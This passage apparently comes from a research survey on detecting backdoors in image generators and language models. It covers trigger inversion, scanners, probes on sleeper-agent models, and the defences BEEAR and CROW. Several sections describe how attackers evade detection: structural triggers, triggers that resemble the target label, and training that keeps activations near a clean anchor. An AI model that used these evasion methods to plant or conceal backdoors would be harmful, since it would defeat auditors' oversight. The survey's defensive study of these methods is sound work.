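If the network's error on normal steps is at most η and a backdoor shifts a step by δ, the error is at most η on a clean prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η on a triggered one, so this method is guaranteed to separate the two only when ‖δ‖ is more than 2η. A backdoor that changes the picture only slightly could stay below that limit, much as small changes escaped the training-data filters. The experiments cover four image models and five attack methods, including BadT2I, EvilEdit and Rickrolling, but not IBA.

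### Rewriting prompts instead of judging them

A defender can also disable triggers without detecting them, by rewriting every prompt before it reaches the model, but ordinary paraphrasing is not enough. Chew and colleagues found that one EvilEdit backdoor still worked 100% of the time after words were replaced with synonyms, apparently because phrases close in meaning to the trigger also activated it. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, synonym replacement raised the success rate of a BadT2I attack from 40% to 83%.

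PEPPER instead uses a language model to find a phrase that is distant in meaning but would look the same in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". It also adds harmless detail, because many of these attacks weaken in longer prompts. On realistic captions, PEPPER reduced the success rates of Rickrolling and a personalisation attack to zero, as judged by GPT-4o. It did worse against VillanDiffusion, where one backdoor still worked 73% of the time. UFID reduced that backdoor's success rate to zero, and with the two defences combined, no attack succeeded more than 3% of the time.

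With PEPPER, EvilEdit succeeded 1% to 5% of the time, but this is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because on long captions the attack already failed without any defence. PEPPER's rewriting also changes what the user asked for. Its FID on clean captions was 32 to 43, generally worse than T2IShield's. The backdoor stays in the model, so the protection lasts only while every prompt goes through the rewriter.

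### Triggers that still lower detection

Detection is weakest when the trigger doesn't depend on a single word. On BadT2I, NaviT2I's AUROC fell from 97.0 with a one-token trigger to 89.7 with a whole-sentence trigger. On IBA, where the trigger is the sentence's structure, it was 54.9. Masking one word leaves most of the structure in place, so no word stands out. The whole-sentence trigger had a drawback for the attacker, because 7% of clean prompts also activated the backdoor.

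Ordinary phrases that change a single object are also hard to detect. No detector in any of these tests scored above 85.5 on EvilEdit. Short prompts may be both harder to screen and more favourable to the attacker. Wang and colleagues detected Rickrolling less reliably in short prompts than in long ones, and Chew and colleagues found most attacks more effective in short prompts.

Writing style could also serve as a trigger, but researchers have hardly tested it. Zhai and colleagues tried to train a backdoor that responded to prompts in biblical prose, but it worked on only 28.5% of them and also activated on 16.3% of clean prompts. They judged the attack a failure and did not score their detector against it.

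## Can a defender scan a finished model for an unknown trigger?

A scanner, unlike a run-time filter, examines the model only once, before anyone relies on it. Most scanners use trigger inversion, which means searching, without knowing the real trigger, for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. This works well on many classifiers, but on generators it has worked mainly when the attacker's target output is a fixed picture or sentence.

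### One search for each label

The standard classifier scanner is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. The defender takes some clean images and one label, such as "speed limit", and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give every image that label. The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. An image *x* becomes

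(1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

The search minimises the classifier's error for the chosen label plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. The defender then repeats the search for every other label.

Making a clean classifier read every sign as a speed limit takes a large change to the images, because the change has to hide the features of all the other signs. If an attacker has trained the classifier to read any sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit, a small patch is enough. The defender therefore suspects any label that an unusually small patch can produce.

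Suppose the masks for ten labels cover 88, 91, 94, 96, 99, 102, 105, 107, 110 and 18 pixels. The median is 97.5 and the median absolute deviation is 7. The last label scores 7.7 by the formula that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used to find suspicious names, and no other label scores above 1.3. Neural Cleanse treats a label that scores above 2 as an outlier.

This search relies on a short list of labels to try. An image generator has no labels, as An, Chou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elijah*, so the defender can't count how many labels a candidate trigger flips or compare trigger sizes across labels. There are also far too many possible pictures to try each one as a target. Rawat and colleagues' search for hidden outputs in GANs avoided this problem only by starting from the attacker's real target.

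Neural Cleanse also relies on an input that can change smoothly. The defender can make a pixel slightly brighter, see whether the result improves and continue in that direction. This doesn't work with text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. Diffusion models have no list of labels, but their starting noise can change smoothly. Language models have neither a list of labels nor an input that can change smoothly.

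### The shift that a trigger causes in diffusion models

An and colleagues used a side effect of the attack in place of the missing labels. They studied three attacks that put the trigger in the starting noise: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and a version of VillanDiffusion. Normal starting noise averages zero, and a trigger *r* shifts that average to *r*. During training, the attacker adds a little of the trigger to the pictures along with the noise at each noising step. The denoising network therefore learns to remove a little of the trigger at each step, and its predicted noise contains a scaled copy of the trigger.

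Elijah searches for a pattern τ that has this effect, by minimising

Loss(τ) = ‖E[*M*(*n* + τ, *T*)] − λτ‖.

Here *M* is the denoising network, *n* is random noise, *T* is the first denoising step and E is the average over many draws of *n*. The constant λ is the fraction of the trigger that should appear in the prediction. An and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the standard type of diffusion model. The network's predictions for ordinary noise average to zero, so only its response to τ remains. An and colleagues use only the first step because the defender already knows what normal inputs to that step look like and does not have to run the later ones.

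The search returns some pattern for a clean model too, and an all-zero pattern would also bring the loss close to zero. A low loss therefore proves nothing by itself. The defender adds τ to many random noise inputs, generates a batch of images and computes two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images,

*S* = E‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖,

which is low if the model keeps producing the same target. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noisy pictures. A backdoored model should score low on both, because it produces one clean picture repeatedly. A clean model given an unfamiliar input tends to produce varied, poor-quality pictures.

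The defender can set cut-offs from a collection of clean models, accepting a false positive rate of, for example, 5%. If models with other known backdoors are available, the defender can instead train a small classifier on the two scores. An and colleagues tested the second option on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, always training on attacks other than the one being tested, and accuracy was between 98% and 100%. They report comparable results when using only clean models for reference. They also simulated an attacker who knew about Elijah and trained the model to resist it, but this training failed to implant the backdoor.

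### Using more than one step

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, argued that the first step alone gives too little information to recover complicated triggers. To use later steps, a defender needs the right λ for each one. For BadDiffusion, they derived

λₜ = (1 − √αₜ) · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 − αₜ),

where αₜ measures how much of the picture survives one noising step and ᾱₜ how much survives all the steps so far. At the noisiest step in their experiments, αₜ is 0.98 and ᾱₜ is nearly zero, which gives λ = 0.5025. An and colleagues' choice of 0.5 was therefore almost exactly right for the one step they used.

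The formula does not contain the trigger, so λₜ is the same for every trigger. A defender who does not know the noise schedule can plant a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model, measure λₜ for it, and use those values to search for the unknown trigger.

Truong and Le compared PureDiffusion with Elijah on ten combinations of trigger and target, using the first ten denoising steps. PureDiffusion's recovered triggers worked at least as often as Elijah's in every case. With one warning-sign trigger, they produced the attacker's picture 87.5% of the time, compared with 18.75% for Elijah's. With a large stop sign, the rates were 68.75% and 0%. All the rates are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 images. Truong and Le also state that PureDiffusion's triggers were closer to the real ones in every case, but their table shows one case where Elijah's was closer.

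Whether a recovered trigger activates the backdoor matters more than whether it matches the original exactly. In one exceptional case, the trigger PureDiffusion recovered produced the target every time, while the real trigger did so 62.5% of the time.

The 2024 study measured the quality of recovered triggers but not how well the method tells backdoored models from clean ones. Truong and Le (2025) measured this in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*. They also extended the search to 50 steps and added a second loss, which favours a pattern that makes the network's predictions agree even when the random noise differs. Their version flags a model if images generated with the recovered trigger are at least five times more alike than images generated without it, or if the recovered trigger looks unlike random noise, judged by a cut-off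 set on clean models.

Each test catches attacks that the other often misses. When a backdoor had three target pictures instead of one, the image test caught 52% of the backdoored models and the trigger test caught 97%. When the attacker made the trigger resemble noise, the image test caught 97% and the trigger test caught 24%. Together the tests caught at least 97% in both cases.

The next table gives detection accuracy for PureDiffusion, Elijah and another inversion method, TERD. The default triggers are simple shapes such as a white box, and the difficult ones include large or detailed signs.

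| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | default | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | difficult | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff | default | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | difficult | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | default | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | difficult | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

The test used 200 backdoored and 100 clean models, so a scanner that flagged everything would be right 67% of the time. Elijah beats that only in the first row, although An and colleagues had measured at least 98% against the same three attacks. Truong and Le say they kept Elijah's published settings, but do not explain why it did so badly even on default triggers. PureDiffusion's figures may also be worse when another group tests it. In its weakest result, it missed 24% of the VillanDiffusion models with difficult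 triggers, which is already a real limitation.

All these results concern triggers in the starting noise and backdoors in the denoising network. Truong and Le exclude attacks on the text encoder, such as Rickrolling. Their method also doesn't cover BadT2I and EvilEdit, because those attacks put their triggers in the prompt. The image tests also depend on trigger dominance, so they would probably miss a trigger that only added a small object to each picture.

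### Too many candidates in text

A language model's vocabulary can contain about 150,000 tokens, which gives over 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CSO-LLM*. Testing a million of them every second would take a defender more than a century.

Some scanners treat text like an image by searching the continuous space of vectors that represent tokens. A candidate in this space can lie between two words, so the best vector may not match any real word. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the score being minimised also fluctuates so much on large language models that the search may never settle on a trigger or a target.

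Many ordinary words also look like triggers. Li and colleagues backdoored Flan-T5-small, a small language model, which they used to label film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger phrase "Tell me seriously." made it label every negative review positive. They ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The top tokens were words such as "Effective", "adept" and "Handy", which suggest praise even without a backdoor. The token "seriously" came 830th, and the full trigger came 1,892nd among three-token phrases.

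An obvious remedy is to ban words that suggest the target label, but it's hard to choose a cutoff. When Li and colleagues gave the backdoored model the word "seriously" on its own, it assigned "positive" a probability of at least 98%. A ban based on that probability would likely exclude the real trigger.

### Searching for the target instead

A scanner called BAIT searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model replies "Bananas are the safest investment" whenever its trigger appears. BAIT relies on the assumption that the model will complete that sentence without the trigger if given its first token. The defender tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to several unrelated prompts. The replies differ from prompt to prompt after most tokens, but they are all the same after "Bananas".

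This reduces 3 quadrillion candidates to about 150,000, and the number does not grow with the length of the trigger. The method works only if the target output begins the same way each time. It fails on a backdoor that makes a summariser add a positive spin, because those summaries share no fixed sentence.

Code generators are hard to scan even when the attack has a fixed target. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, BAIT produces both false positives and false negatives on these models because code is highly structured. For example, many clean programs continue in the same way after a standard opening, and a scanner could mistake that continuation for an attacker's target. According to the same paper, trigger inversion also cannot be applied to poisoning that uses no trigger, like the attacks Improta studied.

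### Building a trigger one token at a time

Another approach still searches for the trigger but builds it one token at a time. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the defender scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20. The defender then combines each of these with every possible second token, in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats the process for three-token phrases.

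To avoid words that naturally suggest the target, the score penalises candidates whose activation vectors resemble those of genuine positive reviews. The test covered ten Flan-T5-small models, five of them backdoored with "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked in the top five for all five backdoored models, and the full phrase came first in one model and second in another. The method also required banning thousands of tokens, based on how the model rated them before fine-tuning.

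*CSO-LLM*, from the same group, uses a better penalty. For a candidate trigger *z* and target label *t*, the score to minimise is

*J*ₜ(*z*) = *M*ₜ(*z*) + λ*C*ₜ(*z*).

*M*ₜ(*z*) is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of *t*, averaged over clean examples of other labels with *z* added. *C*ₜ(*z*) is the average cosine similarity between two movements in activation space:

φ(*x* + *z*) − φ(*x*) and φ(*x*′) − φ(*x*).

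Here φ gives an activation vector from inside the model, *x* is a review with a label other than *t*, and *x*′ is one that really has label *t*. The first movement is the change in the review's activations when the candidate is added, and the second runs from that review to a genuinely positive one. The word "Effective" moves a negative review towards the positive ones, so it gets a high penalty. The real trigger changes the label without moving the review in that direction. With this score, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

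Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which they had trained to sort questions into seven topics. A detection counted only if the method also found the right target label. The method correctly identified 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, it correctly identified none of the backdoored models and flagged all ten clean ones. DBS, an older inversion method, found 15 of the 40 and flagged nine clean models. For the three-token trigger, the method recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens across 20 models, compared with 13 without the penalty.

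The search was still slow. Li and colleagues limited it to about 58,000 English tokens, reasoning that foreign words would stand out in an English task. Finding triggers of up to three tokens takes about 100 passes through that vocabulary for each label, or roughly 6 million candidates, while an exhaustive search would test 195 trillion. Even so, scanning one model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels took 1,400 minutes on a single graphics card. A version that searches among token vectors took 20 minutes and detected nearly as many backdoors, but it does not reveal the trigger's words.

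An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that suggests the target. The slow version still found all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but neither version found any with "fabulous magnificent". As a side effect, other words of praise also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42% compared with 13% for "Tell me seriously." A run-time filter that removes unexpected words could also delete both trigger words.

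Both studies gave the defender a list of labels, which generators normally lack. Li and colleagues used language models as classifiers with a fixed set of one-token answers, and the defender searched for a trigger for each answer in turn. They believe the search would also work with a fixed set of longer answers, but they leave unrestricted text, which they call the hardest version of the problem, to future work.

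### Making the model reveal its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner that needs only a model's files. It works on models that generate free text and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or target. It uses language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, which lets it avoid searching the vocabulary.

Chat models learn from examples in which special markers show where the user's message begins. If a defender gives the model only the markers just before that message, the model often continues with text resembling one of its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and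 the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

The scanner then has to find the trigger in the leaked text:

1. Remove standard text and duplicates, then group outputs that share short strings of characters.
2. Keep strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, join any that overlap, and use the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.
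4. Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model responds.

The last step is to check each candidate for three signs that it has activated a backdoor. First, the tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. Second, the output becomes more predictable. Third, the output differs sharply from the output without the candidate. These signs are strongest when the trigger produces a fixed sentence, because the output then hardly depends on the user's prompt. In a model whose trigger made it write insecure code, the attention pattern was weaker because the choice of program still depended on the prompt.

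The defender does not have to recover the whole trigger. In one set of tests, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, five tokens in all. In a very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Three or more tokens often worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

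According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested whose backdoor produced insecure code. AI News reports that the scanner outperformed BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, even though ICLScan was given full details of the target behaviour.

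Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with no false positives among them, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. If the rate were 5% and one model in 100 had a backdoor, about 85% of flagged models would be clean.

The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. When one of their own backdoored models generated text freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. That leaves little relevant text in which to search for recurring strings. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed phrase, so the poisoned examples need not share any wording.

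### Triggers that are topics

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the region of meaning around a trigger. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts should come near the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and adds up the differences between their activations in every layer:

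*s*(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos(*h*ₗ(*x*), *h*′ₗ(*x*))),

where *h*ₗ and *h*′ₗ are the two models' activation vectors in layer *l*. A large score means that the suspect is doing something the anchor did not learn.

In one test, the suspect model replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3 above. Neither group met the full trigger condition, but together they gave an auditor a good idea of what it was.

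The rankings of prompt groups were better than chance for all eight backdoored models. They scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on nDCG, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of a list, while random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. Two of the models had an arbitrary string of characters as their trigger, which has no neighbouring topics. The highest-scoring prompts for those models asked for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the string.

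The comparison somewhat favoured the method because the researchers placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand. All the models also had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results suggest that weakening it may be enough. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. After the mildest version of this training on a mixture of prompts, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st out of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

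Recovering the exact condition that triggers a backdoor is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the defender a large advantage by revealing what the backdoored model does, so the defender only had to find out when. Their tools for interpreting the model's internal computations recovered the trigger's meaning in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Held-out tests in the TrojAI programme

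The researchers who designed these scanners also chose most of the models used to test them. TrojAI, a research programme funded by the US intelligence agency IARPA, separated the two jobs. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The programme started work in 2020 and expanded to more kinds of AI in 2022. It added language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023.

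*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares trigger inversion with weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. Weight analysis is fast and did best on smaller models when the defender had a set of reference models. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Scale could cause this. If a backdoor noticeably changed 1,000 weights, they would make up 0.1% of a million-parameter model but only about 0.00001% of a model with 7 billion parameters.

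Trigger inversion took far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. Another objection to methods that need reference models, raised by Li and colleagues, is that a defender who already has a clean model for the same job could use that model instead. This objection is weaker when the reference models do different jobs from the suspect model, as Haselhorst and colleagues' anchors sometimes did.

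Success on images often did not carry over to language. Reese and colleagues report that a detector's general idea might transfer to a new domain, but the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. Reese and colleagues also found weaknesses that a model learns without any attacker, which they call natural trojans. The tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues found to work as a trigger in unaltered data is like this. Trigger inversion can report such a weakness as a backdoor.

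Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call an unsolved security problem. They argue that traditional detection is computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Their argument is too pessimistic for fixed phrases, since the Microsoft scanner detected most such backdoors without searching the vocabulary, but it is consistent with the other evidence on abstract triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues' method provides at most a ranked list of suspicious subjects, and a person still has to work out the trigger.

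## How well do defences designed for language models work?

A defender who cannot find a trigger by scanning can still check a language model's outputs as it runs, or retrain the model to try to remove a backdoor without identifying it. Several such defences did very well in their designers' own tests, but their results are much less consistent when other researchers test them. Few tests involve a hidden goal compatible with the primary task.

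### Guessing the input from the output

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) put backdoors into translation models and chatbots. When the trigger was present, the translation models produced one fixed malicious sentence, and the chatbots gave abusive replies that varied with the conversation.

One test deletes a word from the input or paraphrases it, then measures how much the meaning of the output changes. If deleting one word turns a malicious output into an ordinary translation, that word is probably a trigger. The test suits translation because all correct translations of a sentence mean roughly the same thing. Dialogue is harder because a question can have many good answers with different meanings. One chatbot answered "what 's your name?" with "David" and "what is your name?" with "John", so the test would wrongly treat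 the question as poisoned.

To avoid this problem, Sun and colleagues train a second model to do the task in reverse and predict the input from the output. "David" and "John" are about equally good clues that someone asked for a name, but a random insult is a poor one. Let *x* be the input and *y* the output, and let *x*′ and *y*′ be the altered input and its output. The score is

(1/|*x*|) · |log *p*(*x*|*y*) − log *p*(*x*′|*y*′)|,

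where |*x*| is the length of the input. Suppose a ten-word question has a log-probability of −60 given an insult and −20 given the normal reply that appears when the trigger is deleted. The score is 4. If two harmless replies give −20 and −21, it is only 0.1.

The table compares the reverse model with the deletion test. The translation results are for the smaller of two datasets. The "triggerless" attack uses natural sentences with nothing inserted.

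| Task | Attack | Reverse model: recall | Reverse model: false positives | Deletion: recall | Deletion: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | inserted word | 98% | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| Translation | synonyms | 94% | 4% | 68% | 32% |
| Translation | triggerless | 88% | 12% | 52% | 44% |
| Dialogue | inserted word | 97% | 2% | 96% | 21% |
| Dialogue | synonyms | 93% | 5% | 68% | 34% |
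| Dialogue | triggerless | 86% | 17% | 52% | 45% |

For inserted words, the deletion test's false positive rate was 2% in translation and 21% in dialogue, while the reverse model's rate was nearly the same in both. This supports the explanation that the variety of good replies causes the false alarms.

The reverse model needs clean data for the same task, which a defender could use to train a clean translator instead.

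The abusive replies were also easier to detect than a subtler hidden goal would be. They were real replies to the same lines in film subtitles, but the reverse model had trained on clean data and had probably seen few such insults. A favourable summary, by contrast, uses ordinary words and repeats an article's main facts. It should be about as good a clue to the article as a neutral summary, so the test would have little to detect.

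### Four defences for large language models

CleanGen (2024) runs the suspect model alongside a second model that the defender believes is clean. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues explain in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that a backdoored model assigns a much higher probability than a clean model does to tokens that serve the attacker's goal. CleanGen looks for such tokens during generation and replaces them with the second model's choices. If the suspect model gives "corrupt" a probability of 40% after "The company is" and the second model gives it 0.1%, CleanGen would replace the word. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal, but has to keep two models in memory.

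ConfGuard (2026) needs only the suspect model's token probabilities. In ordinary writing, these probabilities rise and fall, because some words have many possible successors and others have few. When a trigger makes the model output a fixed sentence, every token tends to have a probability close to 1. ConfGuard treats a run of unusually high probabilities as a sign of a backdoor. It therefore can't detect the backdoor until the model has begun writing the malicious text. A slanted answer that is worded differently each time should not produce such a run.

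BEEAR (2024) repairs a model using a form of trigger inversion that searches for the trigger's effect on the activations rather than for its words. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes two alternating steps. In one, the defender finds a vector that, when added to the activations of a middle layer, makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". In the other, the defender adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with that vector added. The defender therefore needs some idea of what the attacker wants. "Sure" is a reasonable target for a backdoor that switches off refusals, but no single opening word identifies a slanted summary.

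CROW (2025) assumes that activations change smoothly from one layer to the next on clean inputs and more abruptly when a trigger is present. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean text with an extra penalty for abrupt changes, which can take the form

Σₗ (1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₊₁)),

where *h*ₗ is the activation vector in layer *l*. The penalty is small when neighbouring layers' vectors point in similar directions. The defender also shifts the input's token vectors slightly in a direction chosen to disrupt the model, and trains the model to stay consistent anyway. CROW needs neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. However, each layer has to change the activations to do useful work, so too strong a penalty could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

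### Opposite results on dirty and clean labels

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested BEEAR, CROW and two defences that influence how a model represents its training examples, RepGuard and DeCE. RepGuard tries to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones, and DeCE changes the training loss. The triggers were a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing.

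In the clean-label attacks, Zeng and colleagues added the trigger only to examples that already had the attacker's label. The table shows the average attack success rate after each defence.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: dirty | Llama-3.1-8B: clean | Gemma-2-9B: dirty | Gemma-2-9B: clean | Qwen2.5-7B: dirty | Qwen2.5-7B: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% | 13.9% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 84.7% |
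| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% | 13.3% | 87.6% | 10.1% | 85.2% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% | 87.4% | 26.8% | 84.8% | 22.4% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 60.6% | 51.8% | 57.5% |

BEEAR and CROW worked well only against dirty-label attacks, and RepGuard only against clean-label ones. DeCE was mediocre against both. A defender who does not know how the attacker poisoned the data cannot tell which defence to use. Zeng and colleagues tested each defence alone, so their results do not show whether a combination would work against both kinds of attack.

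The size of each reduction in attack success is uncertain because the success rates without a defence are identical for all three models in this comparison, and some differ from the rates reported elsewhere in the same study. For one dirty-label attack on Llama, the study reports a success rate of 61% without any defence in one place and 80% after RepGuard in another.

Two of the three datasets are also classification tasks, in which the model sorts news stories by topic or judges whether film reviews are positive. Only the third, which contains harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, involves free text. The pattern held there too. On Llama, BEEAR left success rates of 16% to 22% for dirty-label attacks and 69% to 93% for clean-label ones. But refusing or complying is close to a choice between two labels, and Zeng and colleagues leave open-ended generation to future work.

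### Isolated and mixed features

To explain the split, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned model on the same inputs with and without the trigger, which gives four combinations. In each case they measured *g*, the model's raw score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one. Writing C for clean, P for poisoned and T for triggered, with the model first and the input second, the total shift is

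*g*_PT − *g*_CC = (*g*_CT − *g*_CC) + (*g*_PC − *g*_CC) + *I*.

The first term on the right is the trigger's effect on a clean model, and the second is the effect of the poisoned weights on a clean input. The interaction, *I*, is the remaining effect, which appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present.

In one dirty-label attack on Gemma, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the weights alone almost nothing, and their interaction 18.2. The interaction made up at least 86.6% of the shift in each of the three dirty-label attacks in this analysis, as expected of a backdoor observed from outside.

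Zeng and colleagues then looked for the internal features behind the shift. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of features from a large set (131,000 for Gemma). For any one input, most features are zero. Each active feature adds a fixed direction to the activations, scaled by the feature's strength, so its contribution to the attacker's label is that strength multiplied by how much the direction favours the label.

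For each backdoor, they kept the roughly 60 features whose contributions changed most and sorted them into types by when they were active. The table gives the average activation of one example feature of each type, followed by how common the type was across all 27 dirty-label and 27 clean-label backdoors.

| Feature type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
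|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

An interaction feature is isolated because it is nearly inactive until the backdoor activates. A mixed feature already contributes to the model's normal behaviour, and the backdoor strengthens it. Interaction features were the most common type in every dirty-label backdoor, and mixed features were the most common in every clean-label one.

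This difference fits Tran and colleagues' explanation that training amplifies a trigger when nothing else in the input predicts the label. In a clean-label example, the backdoor can build on features that already respond to the ordinary content. A hidden goal compatible with the primary task might produce mixed features for the same reason, but these experiments did not include one.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that BEEAR and CROW succeed when the backdoor is isolated and fail when it shares features with ordinary behaviour. Their evidence is a correlation. About a fifth of the features in clean-label backdoors were isolated too, and the attacks also differed in which examples the attacker poisoned. Comparing the features before and after BEEAR would test the conclusion more directly by showing whether the defence removes the isolated features and leaves the mixed ones.

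### Detecting a backdoor and controlling it

Researchers had already shown that a language model's activations can reveal a backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on its "sleeper agents", models that it had trained to misbehave only when a trigger was present. A linear probe projects activations onto one direction and uses the result as a score. Anthropic found the direction by comparing the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The scores separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99%.

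The probe did not need examples of the trigger. It also avoided a weakness of spectral signatures, because it used a direction derived from a question about the behaviour instead of the direction in which the activations varied most. But the sleeper agents' behaviour was plainly harmful, and Anthropic had planted it deliberately. A model might not represent a slightly favourable summary as dangerous.

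A feature that detects a trigger may also have no effect on how the model responds to it. For example, if the trigger is Shakespearean English, a feature might detect it perfectly without affecting whether the model obeys a harmful request. Changing that feature would leave the backdoor intact.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether features control the model's behaviour by clamping them, which means replacing their values while the model runs. They ranked each feature by the difference between its average on the inputs to be protected and its average on clean inputs, relative to its normal spread. They replaced the values of the highest-ranked features with those from a reference model and left the rest of the activation vector unchanged. This ranking requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target.

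Clamping worked against both kinds of attack. When the reference was the original model before fine-tuning, the average attack success rate on Llama was at most 8.1% on any dataset for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label attacks. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, these maximums fell to 6.1% and 6.2%. Across all three models, the highest individual success rate was 28.2% with the original model as the reference and 15.4% with the clean fine-tuned one. Accuracy on clean inputs was up to 4.1 percentage points below a clean model's with the original model as the reference, and within one point of it with the clean fine-tuned one.

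These results are good evidence that the clamped features help control the behaviour, but they overstate what a defender could achieve. For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest success rate they reached without much loss of accuracy, and finding that rate requires the real trigger. The ranking also depends on averages over incoming inputs. If only 1% of inputs contain a trigger, a feature's average shifts a hundredth as much as if all of them did. Zeng and colleagues present clamping mainly as a test of their explanation, not as a finished defence.

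### Slanted answers

Das and colleagues come closest to testing a hidden goal that is compatible with the primary task. Their attacker is the company that trains the model and wants it to give slanted answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A chatbot can criticise OpenAI while still answering a question about it properly, much as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spun models still summarised the article.

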